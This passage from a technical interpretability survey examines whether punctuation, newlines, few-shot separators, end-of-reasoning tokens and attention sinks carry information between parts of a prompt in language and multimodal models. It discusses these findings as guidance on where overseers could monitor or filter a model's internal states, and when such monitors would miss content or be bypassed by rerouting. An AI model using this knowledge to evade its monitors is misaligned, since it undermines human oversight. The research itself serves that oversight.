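Models that also process sound follow a similar relay. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, traced it in Qwen2.5-Omni and Video-SALMONN2 Plus with multiple-choice questions about videos of people talking. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly. For each route they blocked attention in a window of seven neighbouring layers, moved the window up through the network, and recorded the relative change in the probability of the model's answer:

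$$\Delta p = \frac{p_{\text{knockout}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}} .$$

For a single video with sound, information moved from the media to the question in the middle layers, then from the question to the last token in the late layers. No important information went directly from the media to the last token. The model used both sound and picture for questions about what someone said, but mainly the picture for questions it could answer from the picture alone.

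The video and audio tokens seem to be unnecessary in the late layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues deleted them from the 3B version of Qwen2.5-Omni after layer 26, and deleted the question's tokens, apart from the answer options, after layer 29. Accuracy went from 50.25% to 49.75% on speech recognition and stayed at about 46.6% on visual recognition. The last token's attention to the video jumps at layer 31, but this jump turns out to carry no useful information.

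The media tokens can also hold content that never reaches the output. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) describes tests with clips whose sound did not match the picture. Qwen2.5-Omni's captions reported the sound correctly in 23% of these cases, against 60% when sound and picture agreed. But when the experimenters decoded the internal states of the audio tokens into words, the correct sound appeared 61.4% of the time. A monitor on those tokens would therefore pick up sounds that are missing from the model's captions. A monitor further along the relay might miss them, so it would be better suited to predicting the answer than to finding out what was in the input.

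When a model receives several separate inputs, information reaches the last token through two parallel streams instead of a single relay. Suharitdamrong and colleagues asked models which of four candidates, such as pictures of instruments, matched a reference item, such as a recording. The candidates came first, followed by the question, the reference and the option letters. In one stream, information from the candidates and the question flowed into the reference, and from there to the last token. In the other, information from the candidates flowed through the option letters to the last token. The letters competed at the last token, since blocking the wrong ones made the right answer more probable.

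Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the content collects late in the prompt because of causal attention. In the video task it collected in the question, and here it collected in the reference item and the option letters. So where to monitor these models depends on how the user lays out the prompt. A monitor that covered only the reference item would have missed whatever went through the option letters.

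## Do punctuation marks and separators carry information between parts of a text?

In ordinary text, the nearest equivalents of an end-of-image token are commas, full stops and newlines. In several language models, these tokens carry content from one part of a text to the next, but the words themselves usually carry much of it too. Some models hardly seem to use punctuation this way.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

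Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found some of the earliest evidence that punctuation marks carry information, which they report in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They studied how GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, track whether a text is positive or negative. A single direction in the residual stream captured most of this sentiment signal. The signal appeared at emotional words such as "horrible", but also at later tokens with no emotional content, including commas, full stops and some nouns. They call this the summarization motif.

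A model can also store a summary on an ordinary word instead of a punctuation mark. Given short prompts such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is", GPT-2 stored a summary on the second "movie", and its last position read from that word as well as from "horrible" and "hated".

Commas mattered more in a test of Pythia-2.8B on short stories about two people. In a typical story, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The prompt ends with "John feels very". The test measured the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for "excited" and "nervous" as the next word.

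To compare the commas with the phrases before them, Tigges and colleagues patched value vectors and held all attention weights at their original values. With the weights $A_{ij}$ frozen, patching the values at a set of tokens $C$ changes a head's output at position $i$ by

$$\Delta o_i = \sum_{j \in C} A_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j) ,$$

where $v'_j$ comes from a story with the opposite preferences. Without the freeze, the model could have avoided the patched commas by attending to other tokens.

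Patching the whole phrases, commas included, reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the words reduced it by 38%, and patching only the two commas reduced it by 37%, so the commas contributed about as much as the words in "John hates parties" and its counterpart combined. The answer moved when the commas' content changed, which is evidence that the model uses that content. It isn't evidence that the content is necessary, because the frozen weights prevented the model from routing information around the commas, and such rerouting would defeat a filter.

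Tigges and colleagues next varied the distance between the preference and the question about it. Each preference phrase now ended in a full stop, and irrelevant text followed, such as "He has a red hat and wears it everywhere". They divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases.

| Irrelevant tokens after each phrase | Effect at full stops ÷ effect at phrases |
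|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 extra tokens, the full stops mattered 15% more than the phrases they summarised. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on such summaries as contexts grow longer. That would help with monitoring, where summaries are most useful for long texts. But 22 tokens is only a sentence or two, so this is weak evidence about prompts of many thousands of tokens. The ratio could also have risen because the phrases lost influence, even if the full stops gained none.

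The effect appears smaller in real text. Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia-2.8B on one-sentence film reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly. Deleting the sentiment direction at every token and layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, while deleting random directions changed it by less than one point. Deleting the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, and Tigges and colleagues stress that this is nearly half of the full drop. The share is only about a quarter when measured by logit difference, which fell by 71% when the direction was deleted everywhere and by 18% when it was deleted only at the commas.

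Tigges and colleagues also replaced the entire state at each comma with the average comma state, and accuracy fell by 19 points, almost the same drop as before. For this task, the commas seem to hold little useful information apart from sentiment. The model still classified about four in five reviews correctly after this change, so their term "partial information bottleneck" seems right.

Punctuation can hold far more than sentiment when a model is trained to compress text into a few tokens. In *NUGGET*, Qin and Van Durme (2023) trained a translation-style model whose decoder sees only a few of the encoder's token vectors. A small network learns which vectors to pass on, and it mostly picks those of commas, full stops and conjunctions. With 10% of the vectors, the decoder could reproduce passages of up to 128 tokens almost word for word. Each chosen vector mainly helped to reconstruct the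 text before it, even though this kind of encoder can attend in both directions. Qin and Van Durme suggest that a model has to understand a segment to predict where it ends, which makes the closing token a natural place for a summary.

However, their decoder had no other source of information, so the result shows what punctuation can hold but not what an ordinary language model stores there. SepLLM, a later design for more efficient attention, uses the same capacity.

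### Facts and rules in a reasoning task

Roughly one number can represent whether a review is positive. Chauhan and colleagues asked whether punctuation also summarises facts and rules. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), a DeepSeek coding model (1.3 billion) and Gemma (2 billion) on RuleTaker, a dataset of short logic puzzles with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". GPT-2 and Gemma reached 96% accuracy, and DeepSeek reached 93%.

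They also reversed the test that kept only the full stops and question marks, setting just those tokens to zero and leaving everything else intact. They call punctuation sufficient at a layer if accuracy stays high in the keep-only test, and necessary if accuracy collapses in the reversed test. In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the twelve layers. In DeepSeek, it was both in only the first of 24 layers. In Gemma, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17 but necessary in none of them.

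The GPT-2 result is less impressive than it looks. When Chauhan and colleagues tested full stops and question marks separately, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. This is expected if the question mark ends the prompt, whatever the full stops contain.

The full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4. At layer 7, accuracy stayed high even when every other token, including the question mark, was set to zero. The full stops must therefore have held enough information at that layer for the last position to rebuild the answer in the remaining layers. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the information passes from the full stops to the question mark around layer 7.

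Oddly, setting only the question mark to zero at layer 7 stopped the model from answering correctly, although all the full stops were intact. The model did better when the ordinary words were set to zero as well. This looks like the same "dilution" that Chauhan and colleagues propose for the question mark at layer 4. They tested the idea at that layer by keeping the question mark, leaving the full stops at zero and restoring a growing share of the other tokens, from one in 15 to four in five. Accuracy fell steadily as more words were restored. Those words contain the facts, so having them should not make a model in its normal state less accurate.

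That oddity is another reason not to rely on the keep-only results. The damage in the necessity test may understate what a full stop carries, because the full stop can recover some of its content from its sentence at the next layer. The damage may also overstate it, because full stops separate one fact from the next, and a model that loses those boundaries could mix up the facts even if the full stops hold no summary. Setting an equal number of ordinary words to zero would help to distinguish these explanations.

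Their interchange test, a form of activation patching, replaces states instead of setting them to zero. They ran a prompt that begins "Dave is nice." and replaced the state at its first full stop with the state at the full stop in "Ben is purple." Then they asked "Is Ben purple?" and counted how often the model answered as though the prompt had contained the sentence about Ben.

In DeepSeek, this score was just above 20% at most layers but jumped to about 60% at layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, though less abruptly, while Gemma showed negligible sensitivity. DeepSeek's 20% is probably a floor, and its peak is still about 40 points higher. An earlier token's state isn't used after the last layer, so a swap there can't affect the answer.

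In both GPT-2 and DeepSeek, layer 4 is also where swapping the words of the first sentence stopped having much effect, so the sentence's content seems to move to the full stop over the first few layers. In DeepSeek, editing a fact at that full stop would work at only about one layer. A swap there before layer 4 probably fails because the full stop then attends to its own sentence again, and a swap afterwards probably fails because the content has already moved to later tokens.

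The results were different for other kinds of content. In a rule such as "If Dave is nice then he is happy", swapping the state at "happy" gave a score of about 50% in GPT-2's first layer and about 5% by layer 6. For general rules such as "All blue things are nice", swapping "nice" gave a score of at least about 40% at every layer of every model. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the models keep drawing on that word at every layer. In DeepSeek and Gemma, however, the score was constant across layers, and a floor on the score would also produce that pattern.

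Chauhan and colleagues offer two explanations for the differences between models. One is the length of the context window, which they say is shortest in GPT-2 and longest in Gemma. But their own comparison of the models lists windows of 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 8,000 for Gemma and 16,000 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek has the longest window and still shows a clear peak at the full stop.

The other explanation is that Gemma learned by distillation, meaning its developers trained it to imitate a larger model's predictions. The sample includes only one distilled model, which is too few to test this. The models also differ in size, position encoding and fine-tuning method. Chauhan and colleagues updated all of GPT-2's parameters but only a small set of added ones in the other two. Perhaps GPT-2 relies on punctuation the most because fine-tuning could change it the most.

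### Separators in few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt shows a model some examples of a task and then a new case, such as "hot → cold, tall → short, big →". The arrows have no meaning of their own, but they seem to carry information about the task. Hendel and colleagues introduced this idea in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), and Todd and colleagues found much the same thing independently, according to *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025).

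The experiment takes the residual stream at the last arrow, at some middle layer, and inserts it at the arrow of a prompt that contains no examples, such as "big →". If the model now answers "small", the inserted vector has told it to produce opposites. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a criterion for success. Let $L_0$ be the model's error with no examples, $L_k$ its error with $k$ examples, and $L_\tau$ its error with no examples but with the task vector $\tau$ inserted. The vector has formed properly if

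$$L_\tau \approx L_k \quad \text{and} \quad L_\tau < L_0 .$$

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) describes the same procedure with an equals sign instead of an arrow, using 100 prompts of 60 examples each to collect the vector for one task.

A successful insertion shows that the model can use a task description stored at one token. This is good evidence for steering, though the setting is easy because a prompt with no examples contains nothing that contradicts the vector. It doesn't show that the model needs the earlier arrows to carry information, since the last arrow in the original prompt can attend to every example directly. The last arrow is also the end of the prompt, so any information that affects the answer has to reach it, and it would look important in any model, as GPT-2's question mark would.

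Researchers need to look at the earlier separators to find out whether separators relay the task from the examples to the new case. Some evidence suggests that the task is spread over several of them. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that task vectors work better when they combine the states from several arrow separators and several layers. If one arrow at one layer held the whole task, combining states would help only by reducing noise.

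The same work conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples and acts like a single representative example. This would limit what the vector can convey, because a single example can leave the task ambiguous. For instance, "2 → 4" fits both doubling and adding two.

An arrow is also an odd place to look for a summary of an example, because it comes before the answer. Under a causal mask, the arrow in "hot → cold" can't attend to "cold", but a mark at the end of the example can. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) puts a tab between each input and its output and a newline after each complete example. The newline corresponds to the full stop after a sentence, and it is the better candidate for a bottleneck between examples.

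### Newlines and planned rhymes

In a rhyming couplet, the newline can carry information about the rhyme. The last word of the first line sets the rhyme, and the model has to produce a matching word about eight tokens after the line break. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the rhyme at the newline. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with a line ending in "rabbit".

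The Anthropic team used a cross-layer transcoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into interpretable features. They found active features for both "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing these and injecting a feature for "green" changed the ending only when done at the newline. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the team found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

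So the Claude result is evidence that the model uses information at the newline, but it doesn't establish that the newline is the only route. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Anthropic team did not analyse the internal states at the last word of the first line.

Later work on open models found that a rhyme is much easier to read at the newline than to change there. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families to predict the coming rhyme word. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted it clearly better at the newline than at the first word after it. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. On general text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the newline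 result doesn't hold for tokens in general.

But a probe can predict many of a model's future tokens even when the model isn't planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a task that requires no planning. They count an internal state as planning only if it causes the later word and also shapes the words that lead up to it.

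Ma and Rui therefore patched the states as well. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright", replaced the state at one token with the state from a line ending in "fear", and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear". These are the rates for five of their 14 models when they patched all layers at once, averaged over five pairs of prompts.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
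|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the newline. None of the other 13 models exceeded 7% there, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though the rhyme could be read from their newlines. In those two models, a monitor at the newline would work, but rewriting the newline would change almost nothing.

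In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced how rhyme information moves from the last word of a line to the newline. Patching the word at a single layer worked well in early layers but stopped working around layer 30. At about the same depth, patching the newline began to work, peaking at 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the rhyme information from the word to the newline. Inserting only what those five heads would have passed on from the other rhyme word gave a rate of 57%. The comma between the word and the newline had almost no effect, so a delimiter's position isn't enough to make it relay information.

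Maar and colleagues reached a similar result with steering vectors in 23 models from four families. For each pair of rhymes, they computed the average state at a given token for lines with each rhyme, then added 1.5 times the difference at that one token. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

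They also tested whether the model needs these tokens by stopping later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to the newline, the last word, or both. Blocking both ruined the rhymes. With only one blocked, the model still planned its rhymes well, though its lines led up to the rhyme slightly less reliably. So the newline in this model is a good place to steer but a poor place to filter, much like token D in the two-route toy example. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that matter most for rhyming attend to both the last word and the newline.

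Very small models don't appear to use the newline. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported that the Claude result had replicated in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to a July 2026 correction, the effective position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, and the newline has no effect in these models. Injecting a feature for "around" at the last token of a Gemma prompt raised the word's probability to 0.457, while the same injection at a newline left the probability at about 0.00000005.

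Jacopin then ran a broader test on four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The features might have been the wrong ones, so the final experiment instead replaced the newline's entire state, at every layer, with the state from a poem that had a different rhyme. The ending changed to the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

In another experiment, Jacopin injected a rhyme word at the newline while the model composed the whole line. That word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end didn't change. An experimenter who checked only the next token would have wrongly concluded that the newline controls what the model writes.

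### The token that ends a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and many close it with a special end-of-thinking token. This token can attend to all of the working, and the whole answer can attend to the token. The answer can also attend to the working directly, so the layout alone doesn't make the token a bottleneck. An overseer might still try to read the model's conclusion at the token before the user sees the answer.

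The experiments on arrows and newlines suggest how to test whether the token that closes a model's working carries its conclusion to the answer. If the answer begins immediately after that token, the token's state has to determine the answer's first word, so a probe that predicts a one-word answer from it proves little. It would be more informative to patch in the state from a run that reached a different conclusion, keep the original working in the prompt, and score the whole answer. The newline edits in Jacopin's models would have passed a test on the first word but failed one on the whole answer. Testing whether the token is necessary requires a separate experiment, in which the answer can attend to the working but not to the closing token.

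### Differences between models and tasks

Neither size nor belonging to the Gemma family explains which models rely on delimiters. Steering at the newline works in Gemma2 9B, but the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B depend on the rhyme word instead. The newline also has no effect in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. This appears to be the same model in which full stops had no effect in Chauhan and colleagues' interchange test, so two quite different experiments gave consistent results for it.

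The contrast with Gemma2 9B also counts against distillation as the reason, because Google trained both the 2B and the 9B model by distillation, yet the 9B model uses its newline. Ma and Rui do not explain why Gemma-3-27B differs from the other models they tested.

The pattern also changes within a single model. In Pythia-2.8B, about two dozen irrelevant tokens were enough to make the full stops matter more than the phrases. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the planning features appeared in only some poems, either because the transcoder missed them in the others or because the model doesn't always plan.

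The task matters too. Maar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on questions with one-noun answers, steering at the question mark or at the token before it. In all 23 models, steering changed both the noun and the "a" or "an" before it. They used whichever position and layer worked best for each pair of nouns, so the result doesn't show whether the question mark matters more than the token before it. The attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contributed little to these answers, and a different head seemed to matter most.

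## Does a token that attracts most of the attention hold information?

A token that attracts most of the attention often holds no information. Many transformers send a large share of their attention to a few tokens, called attention sinks, almost regardless of the input. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. The survey also lists strong delimiters as common sinks, so a delimiter that gets a lot of attention could hold a summary of its segment or nothing.

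Researchers commonly find sinks by adding up the attention each token receives and picking out any token whose total exceeds the average by a large factor, sometimes 1,000. Su and colleagues also require a sink to carry little information, so the answer would be no by definition. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink only by the attention it receives, which leaves open whether it holds information.

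### Why sinks form

The softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to one, so a head that is useful at only a few tokens must still attend to something at the rest. If it spread its attention over ordinary words there, it would add an unwanted mixture of their value vectors to the residual stream. It can avoid this by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) recounts two examples from real models. One attention head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the special beginning-of-sequence token. A head in Llama 2-7B attends to many tokens in computer code but almost only to the first position in Wikipedia text.

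Ran-Milo then analyzed a simple task in which each sequence starts with a beginning-of-sequence token that has no content, and one later token is a trigger. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all tokens so far except the first, and at every other position it has to output zero. Ran-Milo proved that any single-layer softmax model that does this accurately enough must give nearly all its attention to the first token at every position except the trigger.

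The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an ordinary position gave a noticeable share of its attention to an ordinary token. The output at that position has to be zero, so the token's value must be close to zero. But the model also uses that value to compute the average at the trigger position. If two tokens with different contents both have values close to zero, the model gives nearly the same answer for both, although the correct averages differ. Only the first token can have a value close to zero without causing this error, because the task never uses its value.

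For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some ordinary position. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, can solve the task perfectly without attending to the first token. Ran-Milo's trained models behaved as the theory predicts, with strong sinks under softmax attention and none under ReLU attention.

The theorem doesn't cover language modelling as a whole, but it suggests that sinks depend on what a model has to compute as well as on its architecture. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) found the same in models of about one million parameters, where changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink.

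### The first token cannot carry the context

Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. With positions numbered from zero, as in Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, this means that at every layer

$$A_{00} = 1, \qquad o_0 = v_0 .$$

Only attention moves information between positions, and the first position can attend only to itself. Its residual stream therefore depends only on the first token and its position, however many layers the model has. If every prompt starts with the same special token, that state is always the same, so monitoring it would reveal nothing about the prompt.

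In GPT-2, the sink hardly depends on which token comes first. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that tokens in the second half of a text give an average of 56.3% of their attention to the first position. Erasing the first token's identity left this at 56.1%. Replacing its position signal with the second token's reduced it to 1.7%.

Models can nevertheless depend heavily on this token. Xiao and colleagues, whose work Rizwan and colleagues summarise, found that a model's prediction error jumps by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens drop out of its memory, and that keeping four of them prevents this. Yet the heads that attend to the first token seem to contribute little. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by their attention to the beginning-of-sequence token and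 removed the highest-ranked ones. Removing an eighth of the heads lowered Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks from 0.648 to 0.641. Removing a quarter lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.673 to 0.631, so at least some of the removed heads were contributing to its accuracy.

These results are consistent if heads need the sink to stay idle. Deleting an idle head does little harm, but removing the sink makes every idle head add noise. A model can therefore need a token that carries no information about the input.

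Zhu and colleagues let the first token attend to the whole prompt at one layer while the model processed it. Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on four image benchmarks rose from 77.3% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 78.6%. The first token also attracted less attention once its state varied with the input, which fits the idea that it had worked as a sink partly because its state was always the same.

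A later delimiter could still hold a summary, because it can attend to everything before it. Sinks also form at such tokens. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes a test in which an end-of-sequence token was inserted at different places in otherwise identical text. In models with ordinary attention, the inserted token became the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of evaluations. A separate test is needed to show whether such a token holds information.

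### Null sinks and broadcast sinks

Fesser and colleagues distinguish two kinds of sink that look the same on an attention map. A null sink adds almost nothing to the tokens that attend to it, a mechanism they call "adaptive NOP" after the processor instruction that does nothing. A broadcast sink adds the same non-zero vector to every token that attends to it.

The difference shows up in the sink's value vector. Suppose some tokens give the sink $s$ at least $1-\varepsilon$ of their attention in one head, and the head's output at each of them is no longer than $\delta$. For such a token $i$, which gives the sink all but $\varepsilon_i \le \varepsilon$ of its attention, the output is

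$$o_i = (1-\varepsilon_i)\,v_s + r_i , \qquad \lVert r_i \rVert \le \varepsilon V_{\max} ,$$

where $r_i$ is the contribution of all other tokens and $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. It follows that

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon} .$$

For example, if the sink takes at least 90% of the attention, the longest value has length 1 and the output is no longer than 0.05, then the sink's value can't be longer than about 0.17. In principle, a head could also produce a zero output by making several large values cancel, but the bound rules this out when nearly all the attention goes to one token.

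A broadcast sink has a value of ordinary length. If we stack the head's outputs at all the attending tokens into a matrix $O$, and their attention weights to the sink into a column $a_s$, then

$$O \approx a_s v_s^{\top} .$$

Every row is roughly a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix is approximately rank one. The error in any row is at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$.

Neither measurement shows whether $v_s$ varies with the input, as it must if the token is to be of any use to an overseer.

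Fesser and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks to show the difference. In the null task, a single attention head had to leave some tokens unchanged and update the others. It learned to send 99.3% of its attention to a dedicated token when the current token should stay unchanged, and 1.2% otherwise. The dedicated token's value vector was about 125 times smaller than an ordinary token's. In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to find one particular token in each sequence and add a rotated copy of it to every position. Both layers learned to give that token more than 90% of their attention.

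They then intervened on the sinks. All interventions except the last held the attention weights fixed and changed only the sink's value. The table gives the error on each task.

| Intervention | Null task | Broadcast task, layer 1 | Broadcast task, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Use the sink's value from another input | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
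| Use an ordinary token's value from another input | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Redirect the sink's attention to other tokens | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

The broadcast task shows that deleting a token's value can be a misleading test of whether it holds information. In layer 1, setting the sink's value to zero ruined the output, but replacing it with the value from another input made little difference. The model therefore depended on the value but got little input-specific information from it. In layer 2, the same swap made the model produce the other input's answer, and the error against that answer fell from 1.914 to 0.230. Swapping an ordinary token's value changed the output by about as much, but not towards that answer.

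Attention knockout redirects attention in the same way as the last intervention in the table, which made the error on the null task nearly eight times larger even though the sink carried no information. Damage from knockout therefore may not mean that the blocked token holds information. Blocking the last image token in Chameleon-7B may have done so much damage because it redirected attention. Setting that token's value vectors to zero while leaving the attention weights alone would help to test this. If the model then performed normally, the token would be a null sink.

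### Sinks in pretrained vision transformers

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, which turns an image into a set of vectors. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens. In its deeper layers, sinks had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every token.

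Interventions on pretrained vision transformers supported this classification. Setting a null sink's value to zero, or replacing it with the value from another image, changed the model's final image representation very little. Replacing the value with an ordinary token's value, or removing attention to the sink, changed the representation much more. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero also changed it substantially.

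But replacing a broadcast sink's value with its value from another image had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. Fesser and colleagues conclude that these sinks add largely the same thing for every image, at least in the heads they tested. So even a sink that contributes a lot to the computation may reveal little about the particular input. Every token in a vision transformer can attend to the whole image, so these sinks could have collected a summary of it, but they mostly didn't pass one on. Delimiters in language models may behave differently, since those models are trained on a different task.

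The number of sinks also depends on the threshold used to define them. In another vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues counted a token as a sink if at least 90% of tokens gave it at least half of their attention. They called a sink null if its value vector was at most 0.2 times the average length of the others, and broadcast if it was at least 0.5 times that length. They found 0.25 null sinks per image, but only 0.02 when they required every token to give the sink at least half of its attention.

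A small value can also have a purpose. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that in Llama-8B the first token's value points away from those of content words. It concludes from an experiment that set this value to zero in layers 2 to 30 that the sink suppresses noise from weakly attended words. If so, "null" is too strong a word for this sink. But the first token's value doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt, so it is still useless to a monitor.

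### A jump in attention that carries nothing

Attention can be very misleading, as it is in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. Suharitdamrong and colleagues tracked attention from the last prompt token, where the model picks its answer. Attention to the video faded through most of the network, then rose sharply at layer 31 and stayed high to the end. From this curve alone, a reader might well conclude that the model uses the video again just before answering.

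The jump came from a few video tokens, mostly the first one in each frame. Their states were much larger than those of other tokens, and their largest values were in the same three coordinates as those of a sink token in the system prompt. Suharitdamrong and colleagues then blocked attention from layer 31 onwards.

| What they blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.24% |
| Last token's attention to video | 42.24% |
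| All text tokens' attention to video | 42.31% |
| All text tokens' attention to video and sound | 42.52% |

The final row matters most because it blocks every direct path from the media to the text in those layers. The result doesn't show that the same video tokens held no information in earlier layers.

### The dispute over visual sinks

In some vision-language models, some image tokens behave as sinks because of the image encoder, while other image tokens become sinks only inside the language model. Researchers disagree about what the encoder's sinks contain.

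Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, found that attention sinks, the tokens that attract unusually large amounts of attention, hold information about the whole image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image encoder typically produces three to five sink tokens per image, which are unusually long vectors. The language model gives each of these 1.13% of its attention on average, compared with 0.15% for a non-sink image token. Luo and colleagues ran image tokens through the language model with no influence from other tokens and recorded which words the model predicted from each. The sinks were strongly associated with "cat" for 300 pictures of cats and with "person" for 300 pictures of people. Non-sink image tokens produced far fewer relevant words.

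They also gave the language model only the sinks, or only the other image tokens. The sinks alone worked well for questions about the general content of simple pictures. Leaving the sinks out improved answers to questions about details in complex pictures.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied the same model in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* and called these tokens "redundant placeholders". They averaged the encoder sinks of each image and compared the averages across 1,000 images. The cosine similarity was above 0.99, so the sinks looked nearly identical whatever the picture showed. Removing the sinks changed the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 52.8.

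Neither result shows that the sinks are empty. When vectors share a very large component, their cosine similarity is high even if they differ in useful ways. Suppose each sink consists of a shared part of length 10 and an image-specific part of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The similarity between two images is then

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.990 ,$$

although the specific part could still identify the picture. Subtracting the average sink before comparing would be a better test. Removing the sinks without loss shows that the model doesn't need them, perhaps because other image tokens hold the same information.

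The word predictions are harder to explain if the sinks are the same for every image, since the model had no other information in that test about whether the image showed a cat or a person. The encoder's sinks most likely hold a rough description of the image that the model can also get elsewhere. A monitor might use them to find the main subject, but filtering them would achieve nothing.

Fan and colleagues report that the language model largely ignores the encoder's sinks. This still directly contradicts Luo and colleagues, who measured about seven times the normal attention to these sinks. Fan and colleagues counted tokens with a length above 75 as sinks, while Luo and colleagues counted those above 100, so they may have studied somewhat different tokens.

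Whether a sink holds information may also depend on the encoder and its training. According to *Tango* (2026), some sinks in the SigLIP encoder always sit in the corners of a video frame and have little to do with its overall meaning. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) describes a model in which image and text pass through the same transformer and the training loss counts only text predictions. The model tends to compress information useful for generating text into a few image tokens, which then act as sinks. This resembles what happens at Chameleon's end-of-image token and suggests that a sink can come to hold information when training rewards it.

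### Sinks that arise in the language model

The sinks that arise inside the language model look much emptier. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested ten vision-language models. In seven of them, a few image tokens away from the object in question took between a quarter and four-fifths of the attention to the image. What these tokens had in common was the direction of their keys. With $k_j$ for an image token's key, $\bar{k}$ for the average image key and $k_t$ for the key of the main sink in the text, Zhang and colleagues computed

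$$c_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_t - \bar{k})}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k} \rVert \, \lVert k_t - \bar{k} \rVert} .$$

This score separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models. When Zhang and colleagues gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention to the image.

They then removed the part of the sinks' keys that pointed in this direction and left the values unchanged. In the four models with ordinary full attention, the freed attention went back to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three points. Qwen3-VL-8B kept the same answer 99% of the time. The image token it attended to most never lay on the object in question before the edit, but did in 47% of cases afterwards. Removing the sinks therefore made the attention map more informative, with little effect on the model's answers.

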